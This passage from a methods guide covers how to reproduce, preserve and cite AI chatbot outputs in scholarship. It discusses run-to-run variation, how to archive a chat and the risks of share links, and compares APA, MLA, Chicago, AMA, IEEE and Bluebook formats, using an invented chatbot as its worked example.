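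It is more realistic to assume that some tokens are more likely to match than others. In the Feynman experiment, the first 102 tokens never varied, but the 103rd did. Suppose 196 of the 200 tokens are certain to match and the other four each have an independent 50% chance. The average chance is still 99%, but the whole answer matches only one time in 16, or about 6%. For any given average, equal chances produce the most exact matches, so 13% is the highest possible rate when the average is 99%.

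If an editor reruns a prompt and doesn't get the quoted 200-token passage, that is very weak evidence that the author invented it, so an editor who relied on this test would accuse many honest authors. A match would be much better evidence that the quotation is real, since a long invented passage is unlikely to appear by chance.

### The same conclusion in other words

Most readers wouldn't care whether an answer said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" or "New York City", because both are true. If an author paraphrases an output, getting the same conclusion again matters more than getting the same wording.

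Researchers often use embeddings to measure how similar two answers are in meaning. Software converts each answer into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and then compares the lists. A score of 1 means that the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction, and a score of 0 means that the texts are unrelated. Lee (2026), in *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions*, had GPT-4.1 write exercise plans for six cases, 20 times each, at a temperature of 0. No two of the 120 plans were identical, yet plans for the same case had an average similarity of 0.955. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored almost the same, 0.950, but largely because it often produced the same text again, with only 33 different texts in total.

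Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026), in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, asked each model 15 questions about bird flu 30 times. The average similarity was 0.932 for GPT-5 and 0.968 for Gemini.

Those figures are less impressive than they look because the team converted the scores to a scale on which unrelated texts get 0.5. GPT-5's 0.932 corresponds to about 0.86 on the usual scale. GPT-5 scored higher, at 0.962, when the team reworded each question in five ways, but for that test they compared the averages of the 30 answers to each rewording. Averaging removes much of the variation between single answers, so the higher score doesn't show that a reader who rewords a question will get a more consistent answer.

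Embeddings also measure the wrong thing for many citations. The student wants to cite the date in an answer about Fleming, but if one answer gives 3 September and another gives 28 September, and they are otherwise identical, they would probably get a score close to 1.

For a specific claim, a better method is to extract it from each answer and count how often it recurs, much as Atil and colleagues did with multiple-choice answers. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5's responses to fixed questions about two research papers were about 92% stable across repeated runs. The student could ask her question in 20 new chats and write down each date. If all 20 answers give 3 September, she can be 95% confident that the model gives some other date less than about 14% of the time. She would still need another source to check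 whether 3 September is right.

Answers to open-ended questions are harder to reproduce, and even the conclusion may change. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, repeatedly gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same 1,000 customer comments and asked for things like the top three complaints. They used embeddings to match themes with different names, so that rewording alone wouldn't count as a change. Theme churn, the share of themes in two lists that have no match in the other list, averaged 0.765, so most themes changed from one run to the next. For comparison, two lists of five themes with only one in common have a churn of 0.8.

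Churn fell to 0.104 when software had already assigned the comments to a stored set of themes and the model worked from that set. A sociologist using a model to analyze the themes in 200 interviews should therefore settle the themes before asking it to count anything. If she wants the model to propose them, she should run it several times and report which themes recurred.

### Matter of Weber

A New York court faced this problem in *Matter of Weber* (2024). Owen Weber had accused his aunt, who managed a trust for him, of keeping a house in the Bahamas too long. His expert witness, Charles Ranson, estimated what the trust would have gained if she had sold it in 2004 and invested the money. Ranson had used Microsoft Copilot to check his calculations, but he couldn't remember what he had typed or say what sources Copilot had relied on.

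The court also asked Copilot for the value of $250,000 invested in the Vanguard Balanced Index Fund from 31 December 2004 to 31 January 2021. Copilot returned $949,070.97, which didn't match Ranson's figure. On two other court computers, the same question produced $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. The judge, Jonathan Schopf, acknowledged that the differences were not large but wrote that "the fact there are variations at all" called Copilot's reliability into question.

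A stronger objection than the variation between the figures, which the opinion also makes, is that nobody could explain how Copilot had arrived at any of them. The highest and lowest figures differ by about $2,800, or 0.3%, which is small for an estimate that also seems to have ignored taxes and fund fees. If all three computers had returned $949,070.97, the court would still not have known whether it was correct. A spreadsheet with the fund's published returns would have given a single answer and shown every step.

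The court had already found Ranson's calculations unreliable for other reasons, though people sometimes cite the case as though the varying figures had decided it. He had started the calculations more than three years too early, for example, and had left out the $485,000 for which the house eventually sold. The court held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before introducing it, and that such evidence should go through a hearing on whether the relevant field generally accepts the method. It didn't require that software produce the same figure every time.

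### Whether a source has to be reproducible

Scholars cite many things that nobody can repeat. A sociologist can't rerun an interview with a factory manager, who would answer differently the second time, if only because he had already heard the questions. A seismologist can't repeat an earthquake. If scholars can cite these, it seems unfair to reject a chat with an AI model because the same output can't be produced again.

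Defenders of a reproducibility rule can reply that other people can still question the manager and compare his account with his colleagues', and that other stations will have recorded the earthquake. A follow-up question to a chatbot, they can add, produces only more generated text, which may not accurately explain how the first answer was produced. But they are then requiring a way to test a source's claims independently, rather than requiring that the source be repeatable. AI outputs can sometimes meet that requirement. The student can compare the chatbot's date with a biography, and anyone can check its arithmetic.

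The disagreement also appears in the essays collected by Binz and colleagues. Schulz and his co-authors compare language models to knowledgeable research assistants, who do good work but make mistakes. Nobody expects two assistants to summarise a box of letters in the same words. Bender, Bergstrom and West object that the randomness of the outputs undermines systematic reviews, which are supposed to follow a search procedure that others can repeat.

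What a reader needs to be able to repeat depends on the claim. If a historian writes that a chatbot left Howard Florey out of an answer about penicillin on 4 May, a reliable record of that answer is enough, as it would be for a remark in an interview. If she writes that the chatbot usually leaves him out, other researchers must be able to ask the question many times and find that he is missing about as often, even if the wording of the answers differs. If a student cites a chat for the date penicillin was discovered, getting the same date again does little to support it, because a model can repeat the same error consistently.

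Ozturk and Aydiner similarly distinguish generating the same answer twice from checking the same record twice. A reader doesn't need to query the model to confirm that nobody has altered a record, but an unaltered record can still contain a false answer.

When a model's output is code, readers can run it without needing the model to write it again. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) had models carry out the same data analysis ten times and found that the results could differ even at a temperature of 0. An economist can avoid most of this problem by publishing the program the model wrote, along with her data.

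### Models that readers can run themselves

Schulz and his co-authors recommend open models as the solution. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so no company can quietly change or retire a reader's copy.

Suzuki ran Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, on a single GPU, using a software feature that removes the effect of batch size. He sent it the same 70 prompts he had given the commercial models and collected 700 outputs over two days. Outputs for the same prompt were identical to the last character. When he turned the feature off and sent prompts from eight sources at once, the output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the label on 5. Turning the feature on eliminated this variation but made the run take 18% longer.

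To give readers the same chance, an author has to record:

- the exact file of parameters
- the software that ran the model, with its version and settings
- the type of GPU
- the temperature and the seed
- the complete input, including any system prompt and retrieved documents

The GPU belongs on the list because Suzuki's outputs changed when he switched to another type. A reader in 2045 may have the right files but no working GPU of the same type. The reproducible mode also doesn't work with every open model. Suzuki couldn't run Qwen3.8-27B in it.

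An open model isn't always a suitable replacement. The economist with 300 drug discoveries could use one for her table if it made few enough errors, but the historian who studies what ChatGPT tells the public about penicillin has to use ChatGPT, no matter how hard its outputs are to reproduce.

Making outputs too repeatable can also hide how much they vary. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic systems and in favour of studying the spread of a model's outputs. A researcher who fixes every setting and gets the same answer 1,000 times still has only one observation, and the model might have given a different answer with almost any other seed. To support a claim about what a model usually says, she should vary the seed and publish the list of seeds so that readers can reproduce the whole set of outputs.

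Even without the right GPU, a reader who has the model's parameters can test a quotation in a way that no commercial chat app allows. She can run the prompt and the quoted passage through the model and calculate how probable each word was at that point. If several words had almost no chance of appearing, the author has probably misreported the prompt, the settings or the quotation.

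## Saving the output so that a reader can check it

Most readers can't rerun the model that an author used, so they depend on a saved copy of its output. For example, a historian who studies popular accounts of penicillin might write that on 4 May 2026 a chatbot explained how penicillin became a medicine without mentioning Howard Florey or Ernst Chain. To check her claim, readers need to see both her question and the chatbot's answer, and have some reason to think she hasn't changed either.

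### What to save

She should make the record as soon as she thinks she may use the output, because some details are hard to recover later.

1. Save the whole chat as text, from the first prompt to the last answer, along with any files she uploaded. Save a PDF or screenshots too, since copied text can lose links and formatting.
2. Write down the product, the model version, the date and time, and whether she used an app, a website or a programming interface.
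3. Write down the settings she can see, such as memory and custom instructions, and any tools the chatbot used. If it retrieved web pages, list them and save the ones that matter.
4. Leave the original file alone. If she shortens or corrects the text for publication, she should do so in a second file and note what she changed.
5. Deposit the original where readers can open it, and link to the deposit.

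The saved record may need to list the model version for each answer. Anthropic's *Conversation management* lists help articles on why Claude "switched models in your conversation", so a single chat can contain answers from more than one model.

How much an edit matters depends on how the output is used. College of DuPage Library's *Chicago / Turabian* reproduces an example note from *The Chicago Manual of Style* that describes ChatGPT's instructions for pizza dough as "edited for style and accuracy". Such editing is fine for a recipe. But if the historian edited her chatbot's answer for accuracy, she would have to add Florey, which would remove the omission she is using as evidence.

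### What studies of chatbots have to report

In *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025) present CHART, a checklist of what to report in studies that test chatbots' health advice. They began by reviewing 137 such studies from ChatGPT's first year. Fewer than 40% reported basic details such as the date of the queries, the number of chat sessions or the number of prompts.

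CHART asks researchers for:

- the name, version and release date of each model and chatbot
- the prompts, and how the researchers developed them
- the route by which they reached the model
- the day, month, year, city and country of the queries
- whether each prompt went into a separate chat
- every output, and where readers can find the data

The city is worth recording because a chatbot that searches the web could find different pages in different places. The checklist has no separate item for temperature, web search or retrieved pages, so the historian should add those. She can skip many of the other items, such as how the researchers chose their sample size, if she is quoting only one answer.

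*Appendix A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram*, a completed checklist from a study of five chatbots, gives versions for four of them, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and lists the fifth as "Copilot (version not specified)". It also gives the dates of the queries, so a later reader could at least narrow down which models Microsoft was using at the time. *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models* gives model identifiers, access routes and test dates that were recorded during the study, which is much easier than reconstructing them when a referee asks.

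### What the metadata formats leave out

Developers use formats such as CITATION.cff and CodeMeta to record details such as a program's authors and version in a form that other software can turn into a reference. In October 2026, Van-Lane and colleagues reported that neither format has standard fields for a language model's state, its sampling settings or the provenance of its training data. The historian therefore has to put what she knows in an ordinary text file next to the transcript, which people can read but a database can't search reliably.

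Even with the fields added, she wouldn't know what to put in them. Van-Lane and colleagues cite an index that scores AI developers' transparency out of 100. The average score was 37 in October 2023 and 58 in 2024. Silvello thinks tracing outputs to training data is realistic only for open models whose developers have documented the training texts.

For a citation, not knowing the model's state or sampling settings matters more than not knowing its training data. Readers need the state to tell exactly which system produced the answer, and the settings help them judge how much another answer might differ. The historian doesn't need the training data to show that the chatbot left Florey out, though it would interest someone who wants to know why.

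Van-Lane and colleagues describe a voluntary Model Influence Statement, in which authors say what AI models contributed to a paper. It accepts "unknown" as an answer, because authors required to give information they can't get may ignore the form or make something up. The same rule suits chat records, since authors usually won't know the temperature or system prompt. But the statement treats prompts as optional, so an author who cites a particular output still has to save the transcript.

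### Where to keep the record

| Place | Durability | Control | Privacy | Proof of authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share link | Poor | Author and provider | Usually open to anyone with the link | Fairly good, since the provider hosts the text |
| Appendix | As good as the publication's | Author, then publisher | Author can remove details first | Author's word only |
| Web archive | Good, if the copy is complete | Archive | Public and hard to withdraw | Good, since a third party copied the page |
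| Repository with a persistent identifier | Very good | Author chooses the files, repository keeps them | Author can remove details first | Shows the deposit date, but not that the transcript is genuine |

A share link takes seconds to make, but it can stop working or its contents can change. According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a link to a chat stops working if the user deletes the link, the chat or her account. A graduate who closes an old account could therefore break the references in her dissertation. A user can also update a link to include later messages, after which the page no longer matches what she cited. Because OpenAI hosts the page, the company can also remove it or end the sharing feature.

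Only eligible members of the same workspace can open a link shared from a university's ChatGPT Edu account, so an external examiner could not read the conversation. The page may also include messages the student added after sharing the link.

Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats* explains that Claude users on Team and Enterprise plans can't create public links and that shared chats leave out attached files. If a student uploaded an article and asked for a summary, her reader would see the summary without the article. Mistral AI tells users of its chatbot that they can't currently revoke access to a shared chat. This protects readers if an author changes her mind about sharing, but it also means that someone who shares the wrong chat can't withdraw it.

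A share page may not name the model. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 shared chats from five services for *ShareChat*. They could extract the model version from ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini pages but not from Claude or Perplexity pages, and they could extract message times only from ChatGPT and Grok pages.

### How long share links last

No study seems to have followed a set of share links over several years. The closest evidence comes from ChatGPT links on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. *DevGPT* (Xiao, Treude and colleagues, 2023) found that 2,540 of 2,708 links in code files (94%) still opened in October 2023. The sharing feature was less than five months old then, so this is weak evidence of how many links will still open in ten years.

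Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of ChatGPT in Software Development*, searched GitHub for links to shared chats up to June 2024 and discarded 1,869 of 7,838 results (24%) as invalid. Some users had stopped sharing their chats, but other results were malformed addresses that may never have worked, so the 24% is not the rate at which links stop working. The invalid share was 1% in commits, which record changes to code, and 56% in issues, where people report bugs. The age of the links alone seems unlikely to explain this gap.

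Share links are probably most like links to temporary drives, because the owner can stop sharing at any time. *Research Artifacts in Software Engineering Publications (2024)* checked links to the code and data behind papers from 2017 to 2022 and found that 9.4% were dead, including 11.8% of links to personal homepages and 32.6% of links to temporary drives.

A page can also stay online while its content changes. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion (2026)* describes a study of theses at one university in which 23% of the web references were dead and the rate of changed content was about 50%.

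### Shared chats in search results

A share link can expose a chat to far more people than its creator intended. In August 2025, *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025) reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok chats, including medical questions and at least one password. Google had also indexed over 4,500 ChatGPT chats. The ChatGPT users had chosen an option that came with a warning about search results, whereas Grok's share button gave no such warning.

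Users can still create ChatGPT share links, but OpenAI has removed the feature that let Google index the chats (Fortune, 2025). Nolan writes that OpenAI "pulled the feature entirely", which could sound as though the share links had ended too.

In July 2026, shared Claude chats were also exposed through search. Nolan (2026) reported in *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot* that the chats had stopped appearing in that search, but that many of the pages still opened for anyone with the link. Nolan also put the number of ChatGPT chats exposed in the earlier incident at almost 100,000, far above the first count. Anthropic said that it doesn't give search engines a directory of shared chats and that third parties may archive them, as with any public web page.

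An author who may want to cite an answer should therefore ask her question in a new chat, where she hasn't mentioned her health or her employer. If the chat does contain private material, Augusta University explains that APA allows her not to cite the specific chat. She can describe it in the text and put the relevant prompts in an appendix.

### Archives and deposits

A web archive, such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, copies a page and records when it did so. If the historian saves her share page there, readers get a copy that came from the provider's server and that she can't edit. Some authors use "Robust Links", which archive a page when the author cites it and give readers both the live page and the copy.

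A scholar should read the archived copy to the end, because archives don't always capture text that a page loads after opening. Yan and colleagues used the Wayback Machine to find the addresses of shared chats, but they then opened the pages in an automated browser. For Claude, their software had to click a bar to display the model's reasoning, which is the kind of text an archive may miss.

*The Chicago Manual of Style* asks for the address of a publicly archived copy, but the examples that College of DuPage Library reproduces use ordinary share links, which make the output public without archiving it.

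An appendix works well for a few short chats, but a repository is better for longer records. Zenodo gives each version of a deposit its own DOI, plus one for the deposit as a whole. The historian should cite the DOI of the version she used, so that a later correction doesn't change what her readers see.

Xiao and colleagues put their collection, including the content of the shared pages, on Zenodo. Readers can therefore look up a chat there even if the user has since deleted the link. This helps readers check the research but is awkward for users who thought they had withdrawn their chats. Authors who deposit their own chats should first remove personal details and mark every cut.

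### What a checksum can show

A repository preserves whatever the author uploads. The historian could delete a sentence about Florey from her transcript, deposit the file and have a DOI within minutes.

A checksum is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and changing even one letter almost certainly changes the code. If a reader's copy gives the same checksum as the one in the article, the file hasn't changed since the historian calculated it. But if she deleted the sentence before calculating the checksum, the two will still match.

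A share page is harder to fake, but she could still use one to mislead readers. ChatGPT lets users share a single response without the rest of the chat, so she could tell the chatbot to leave out Florey and then share only its answer. Readers would see genuine output on OpenAI's website without seeing her instruction to omit Florey.

How much proof readers need depends on the claim. They usually trust a sociologist's interview transcripts, and a deposited chat transcript is probably enough for a claim about Florey. If an author accuses a company's chatbot of inventing a crime by a living person, she should also have an archived share page that shows the complete chat.

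### A complete record

In this example, the chatbot, Larkspur, is invented, and so is its answer.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prompt | "How did penicillin become a medicine?" |
| Answer | "Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould was killing the bacteria on a dish he had set aside. He published his discovery in 1929, and by the 1940s his drug was saving soldiers' lives." |
| Context | New chat, no earlier messages, no uploaded files |
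| Attempts | One |
| Product and access | Larkspur website, free account |
| Model version | Larkspur 4.2, from the model menu |
| Date and place | 4 May 2026, 10:15, Leeds, UK |
| Settings | Memory off, no custom instructions; temperature and system prompt unknown |
| Tools and retrieved pages | Web search off, no pages retrieved |
| Editing | None |
| Copies | Text file with checksum, PDF, archived share page |
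| Deposit | Zenodo, version 1, with the DOI for that version |

A referee can check the historian's sentence against this record in a few minutes. He opens the DOI, compares her quotation with the transcript and the archived page, and searches the answer for Florey and Chain. He also checks the number of attempts, in case her article makes a claim about what Larkspur usually leaves out.

### The same record with three faults

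Now suppose the historian replaces the DOI with a link to Larkspur's home page, omits the prompt and names the model only as "Larkspur". The record still includes the answer and the date, so it looks reasonable at a glance.

The referee discovers that the link is bad when he opens it in a browser where he isn't signed in to Larkspur. He sees an empty box for typing a question instead of the historian's answer. If she still has the chat, she can fix this by depositing a copy.

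The reader will notice that the prompt is missing only if he asks what question the model was answering. A question about Fleming alone could explain the answer's omission. He should ask the historian for the exact wording of the prompt and any earlier messages, not a paraphrase from memory.

The missing model name is easier to overlook, since "Larkspur" looks like one. The referee checks the company's website and finds that Larkspur offered two models in May. The historian's sentence about the product can stand even if nobody knows which one she used, but a claim that newer models mention Florey more often could not. She should look for the version in her saved copies and write "unknown" if it isn't there. She shouldn't pick the likelier model or ask the chatbot which one it used in May, because its answer would be unreliable.

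The complete record proves only that the model produced this answer, and the answer is misleading. The deposit has a title, a date and a DOI, so a student who finds it in a search might cite it as a source on the history of penicillin. The historian can make this less likely by stating in the title that the file contains a chatbot's answer, collected as research data.

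## Writing the reference

Once the historian has saved her record, she can write the reference in a few minutes, but its form depends on her journal's citation style. An APA reference starts with the company, an MLA reference with the prompt, and a Chicago reference usually with the chatbot.

The examples below cite her Larkspur chat of 4 May 2026, which the app titled "From mould to medicine". Larkspur's maker, Tarn Computing, is also invented. "URL" stands for the chat's share link unless otherwise stated.

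### APA

APA's current format for a specific chat dates from September 2025:

> Tarn Computing. (2026, May 4). *From mould to medicine* [Generative AI chat]. Larkspur 4.2. URL

The company is the author, and the date is the day of the chat. The title is the chat's own rather than the prompt, which APA prefers to keep out of the reference, as Augusta University explains. Authors can discuss prompts in the text or print them in an appendix. The type of source goes in square brackets, and the tool and model come just before the link.

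According to Prague University of Economics and Business' *Update to GenAI citation rules according to APA*, APA no longer requires references to name the model. Augusta University describes the same change as a recommendation to give the model name, if available, instead of a version. A published example from Kwantlen Polytechnic University gives only "ChatGPT", while one from the University of Puerto Rico at Mayagüez gives "Claude Sonnet 4". The historian knows the model, so she should include it.

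The citation in her text is "(Tarn Computing, 2026)", which could just as well refer to a company report. Kwantlen's examples avoid this by naming the chatbot in the sentence, so she can likewise write, "Larkspur's answer did not mention Florey (Tarn Computing, 2026)." If she cites two of the company's chats from that year, they become 2026a and 2026b under APA's usual rule for works with the same author and year.

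McAdoo (2023), in *How to cite ChatGPT*, explained why the company comes first. Readers couldn't retrieve a chat in April 2023, and APA had ruled out the personal communication category because a chatbot isn't a person. McAdoo therefore reasoned that quoting one was more like sharing an algorithm's output, and that writers should credit the algorithm's author. Adapting APA's template for software produced entries of this kind:

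> Tarn Computing. (2026). *Larkspur* (Version 4.2) [Large language model]. URL

Here the URL opens an empty chat rather than the cited answer, so McAdoo suggested giving the prompt in the text and putting long answers in an appendix. The entry needs only a year because the version number was meant to supply a more precise date. At the time, OpenAI labelled ChatGPT's versions by date, as in "Mar 14 version".

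In the post, McAdoo asked ChatGPT for references to support what it had written about the left and right brain. ChatGPT gave five, but McAdoo could find only four. The DOI of the fifth belonged to a different article. McAdoo suggested that it might be better to read and cite the real articles than to use the model's interpretation of them.

OpenAI began testing share links less than seven weeks later, so the assumption that readers couldn't retrieve a chat was already becoming false. APA published its template for citing a specific chat more than two years after that, and kept the company as the author.

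APA still accepts a reference to the tool in general for work such as translation or the economist's table of 300 dates:

> Tarn Computing. (2026). *Larkspur 4.2* [Large language model]. URL

This URL leads to the tool, and her paper has to explain how she used it. Trinity University (2025) gives its students the same option when a chatbot has no share links and lets them add the transcript as an appendix.

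### MLA

An MLA entry has no author:

> "How did penicillin become a medicine?" prompt. *Larkspur*, version 4.2, Tarn Computing, 4 May 2026, URL.

MLA advises against listing an AI tool as the author, following publishers' policies, including that of its own journal, *PMLA*. The entry therefore opens with a description of what the tool generated, usually the prompt. The tool, Larkspur, is the "container", MLA's word for the larger work that holds a source, as a journal holds an article. The entry then gives the model version, the company as publisher, the date of the answer and the link.

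The in-text citation is a shortened prompt, "('How did penicillin')". This is slightly odd, since it uses the historian's words to cite the model's. It also becomes confusing if she cites several answers to one question. The entries for ten answers from the same day would differ only in their links, so she would need to number the attempts in the descriptions.

In a long conversation, the opening prompt may be a poor description of the passage she quotes. MLA allows a more general description, such as "Penicillin's development as a drug prompt". If she had asked for a poem, the entry could begin with the poem's title or first line.

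Since its August 2025 revision, which St. Charles Community College reproduces, MLA has recommended naming the model and preferred a stable link to the conversation. It accepts the tool's general address only if the tool can't provide such a link. The older examples, still in the University of Valley Forge guide, use a general address and identify the version of ChatGPT by its date. According to a footnote in that guide, ChatGPT had no built-in way to create a link to a conversation, but writers could use a browser extension to do so.

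### Chicago

The Chicago Manual of Style's question-and-answer page, *Citation, Documentation of Sources*, advises that most types of writing need only name the tool in the text, without a formal reference. The historian could write, "Larkspur 4.2's account of how penicillin became a medicine, generated on May 4, 2026, did not mention Florey."

For a research article she may want a note as well:

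> Larkspur 4.2, response to "How did penicillin become a medicine?," Tarn Computing, May 4, 2026, URL.

If her text already includes the prompt, the note can omit it and begin "Text generated by Larkspur 4.2". She has to mention any editing of the answer, but not a change of font or a switch to curly quotation marks. The page's sample notes name only "ChatGPT", but the manual's own examples, which College of DuPage Library reproduces, also give a version number, which makes them more useful to readers.

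AI text doesn't usually go in a Chicago bibliography. If an instructor or editor insists, the developer comes first:

> Tarn Computing. Response to "How did penicillin become a medicine?" Larkspur 4.2, May 4, 2026. URL.

The name listed first depends on where the citation appears. McMaster University's *How Do I Cite Generative AI?* explains that in a note, the tool counts as the author and its developer as the publisher.

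Chicago's position on this has softened. The 2023 version of *Citation, Documentation of Sources* said that ChatGPT was the author of its text. It also treated chats like emails or phone calls, and told writers to keep them out of bibliographies, because other people couldn't open them without the user's login. The current answer contains neither statement, and its notes use links from ChatGPT's Share button.

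Writers still leave chats out of the bibliography, even though the explanation that readers can't retrieve them no longer holds. Okanagan College Library's *Researching with Artificial Intelligence* notes that the Chicago manual treats chats like personal communications and social media posts. Many of those posts are public, so being retrievable evidently isn't enough for a source to be included in a Chicago bibliography.

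Share links may not last, but the historian also has a DOI for her deposited transcript. MLA style calls for a stable address and Chicago style for a publicly archived copy, so the DOI arguably suits both better than the share link. In an APA paper, she can keep the share link in the entry and give the DOI in the text.

### AMA, Vancouver and IEEE

The style of the American Medical Association (AMA) has no reference entry for a chat. Butler University's *AMA Style Citation Guide* reproduces the manual's rule that descriptions of AI use belong in the running text and not in the reference list. For a study, authors give the tool, version, manufacturer, dates and prompts, and explain exactly what they did. The historian's methods section might contain this sentence:

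> On May 4, 2026, we entered the prompt "How did penicillin become a medicine?" in a new chat with Larkspur (version 4.2, Tarn Computing), with web search off.

AMA compares its treatment of chatbots to its policy on statistical software, which it already reported in the text. McAdoo also started from software but arrived at a reference entry, because APA already had a template for software. Much of the disagreement between AMA and APA about chatbots therefore comes from an earlier difference in how they handled software.

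Vancouver style, the numbered style used by many medical journals, has no official rule for citing AI output. McMaster University considers personal communications and software the closest models, depending on the context. UBC Wiki follows the software chapter of *Citing Medicine*, the US National Library of Medicine's guide. UBC Library keeps AI content out of the reference list, but Robert Gordon University's *Vancouver Templates* gives it a numbered entry that starts with the program's name. Students should use their university's version. Researchers should probably leave the chat out of the reference list, since the journal is likely to follow ICMJE recommendations.

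The engineers' organization IEEE has authors disclose AI-generated content in the acknowledgments. Its March 2025 style manual, as quoted by McMaster University, requires them to name the system, identify the sections that contain its output and briefly explain how extensively they used it. If the historian published in an IEEE journal, she could write, "Section III quotes an answer generated by Larkspur 4.2, without changes."

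The IEEE manual has no format for a reference to a chat. SMU, a university in Texas, reports a statement from an engineering librarians' mailing list in which IEEE representatives advised that AI material "is not considered a valid reference". This report is second-hand, but it is consistent with the manual's lack of a format. McMaster adds that IEEE recommends *The Chicago Manual of Style* for "any usage" its own manual doesn't cover. An author could read this as permission to use Chicago's note, but the recommendation may only concern matters such as hyphens and capitals, so it wouldn't be a safe basis for a disputed reference.

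### The Bluebook

*The Bluebook* is a citation manual taught at many American law schools and used by law reviews and courts. LawSites' *New Bluebook Rule on Citing to AI Generates Criticism from Legal Scholars* (2025) describes Rule 18.3, in the 22nd edition of May 2025, as the manual's first standard format for citing generative AI. The rule requires authors to save a screenshot of the output as a PDF, according to ABA Journal's *Latest 'Bluebook' has 'bonkers' rule on citing to artificial intelligence*. It has three parts, including one for large language models and one for search results.

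According to FindLaw, Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI was the first to criticize the rule, which he and others found inconsistent and unclear. Susan Tanner, a law professor at the University of Louisville, called it "bonkers". In a book review, Gunder (2026) concludes that the format is "deeply flawed".

A common complaint is that the rule specifies the format in detail but doesn't address when a lawyer should cite AI at all. WisBlawg's *The Bluebook's New AI Citation Rule Misses the Mark* (2025) makes this point in support of Gunder, who thinks some citations of AI output are appropriate. A lawyer who argues that a shop's chatbot promised her client a refund has to cite the chatbot's answer. But if she needs authority for a point of contract law, she has to cite a case or a statute, and having a neat format for citing ChatGPT may tempt her not to look for one. Courts have already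 had trouble with briefs that rely on AI, so the omission matters more in a legal citation guide than it would in a guide for literature students.

LexBlog objects that the rule forces digital material into a paper-like form. This seems right about the screenshot, which can cut off text and lose the links in an answer. But requiring a saved copy is sensible, and neither APA nor MLA makes a saved copy part of the reference. A text file and an archived share page would preserve the answer better than a screenshot.

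Canadian lawyers have another model. The Canadian Open Access Legal Citation Guide, which UBC Library summarises, would produce this entry:

> Larkspur, 4.2. Response to "How did penicillin become a medicine?" (Tarn Computing, 4 May 2026). URL

Writers also have to describe any additional prompts in parentheses. This is useful because a reader would think very differently about the answer after learning that the historian had told Larkspur to leave out Florey. When a tool isn't public, such as a law firm's private chatbot, the guide calls for details of the public model behind it.

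### What the choice of author implies

| Style | Where the chat appears | What comes first | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| APA, specific chat | Reference list | Company | Shared chat |
| APA, tool in general | Reference list | Company | Tool |
| MLA | Works-cited list | Prompt or description | Shared chat if possible |
| Chicago, usual form | Text or note | Tool, sometimes after "Text generated by" | Shared chat, in a formal note |
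| Chicago, exceptional form | Bibliography | Company | Public copy |
| AMA | Methods or acknowledgments | No entry | None required |
| IEEE | Acknowledgments | No entry | None required |

Listing a company as the author makes it look like a publisher. Readers who see "Tarn Computing. (2026, May 4)" may assume that someone at the company wrote or approved a text about penicillin, as someone at the World Health Organization approves its reports. The bracketed description corrects this impression, but only for readers who check the reference list.

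MLA leaves the author slot empty, which suggests that a tool produced the text. This seems the most accurate of the three approaches, since it doesn't credit the text to anyone who didn't write it. However, the entry looks like one for an anonymous work, which would have had a writer who believed or wanted something.

A Chicago-style note makes an AI output look like a conversation that the historian is reporting. This helps readers understand that they shouldn't expect a published work, but they may also imagine a speaker who could be asked again and would stand by the answer.

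In *Citing the Uncitable*, Genatowski (2026) sorts the styles similarly, saying that APA treats AI as software, MLA treats it as a container, and Chicago treats it as the author of something irretrievable. The description of APA is based on the 2023 format, which linked to the product. That description still fits a general reference to a tool, but a reference to a specific chat now includes the chat's own title and URL.

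Genatowski proposes a flexible format that starts with the name of the person who wrote the prompt. It has fields for the model, the platform, the date, how the author preserved the output and where the archived copy is. The proposal came out of two workshops with about ten participants and several teaching sessions, so it reflects a small group's preferences rather than an established practice.

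The preservation fields would improve any of the major styles. Putting the prompt's author first is harder to justify. It names a real person, but one who is responsible only for the question. The historian would appear in her own bibliography as the author of an entry, even though she didn't write the important part, the answer that omits Florey. Genatowski also applies the idea inconsistently, since most of the templates for particular uses start with the company.

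### APA's company author and the ICMJE rule

ICMJE tells authors not to "list or cite" AI as an author, while APA puts the AI's maker in the author position of the reference. Whether these rules conflict depends on what each organization means by "author".

A paper's byline names the people who take responsibility for it, while the author element in a reference helps readers identify and find a source, and can be a government department or a pseudonym. APA distinguishes between these uses of "author". According to McMaster University's summary, the February 2024 policy for APA journals prohibits naming AI as an author but requires writers who used a model in drafting to cite it with the software template and upload its full output.

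That is consistent as long as the source is the software. Tarn Computing made Larkspur, just as Microsoft made Word. But the 2025 template for a specific chat has a different title, "From mould to medicine", and still lists Tarn Computing as the author. The company didn't write that text, and McAdoo had credited it because it made the algorithm. The revision fixed the link but made the author element less accurate.

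Listing the company as the author arguably complies with the wording of ICMJE's rule, but the company hasn't vouched for the answer, so the entry doesn't provide the accountability the rule is meant to ensure.

Suppose the historian submits her article to a public health journal that uses APA references and follows ICMJE. The safest course is to cite the tool in general:

> Tarn Computing. (2026). *Larkspur 4.2* [Large language model]. URL

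She then gives the prompt and date in the methods section and puts the transcript in a supplement. APA allows a general reference when AI is part of the methodology, and this one credits the company only with the software. A journal that uses AMA style would not require the entry. She can delete even this entry if the editor objects, without losing anything readers need.

She shouldn't try to solve the problem by replacing "Tarn Computing" with "Larkspur", because that would create the AI author that ICMJE prohibits.

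### Common errors

The most common faults can appear together in one APA entry:

> Larkspur. (2026). *Larkspur* (May 4 version) [Large language model]. Address of Larkspur's home page

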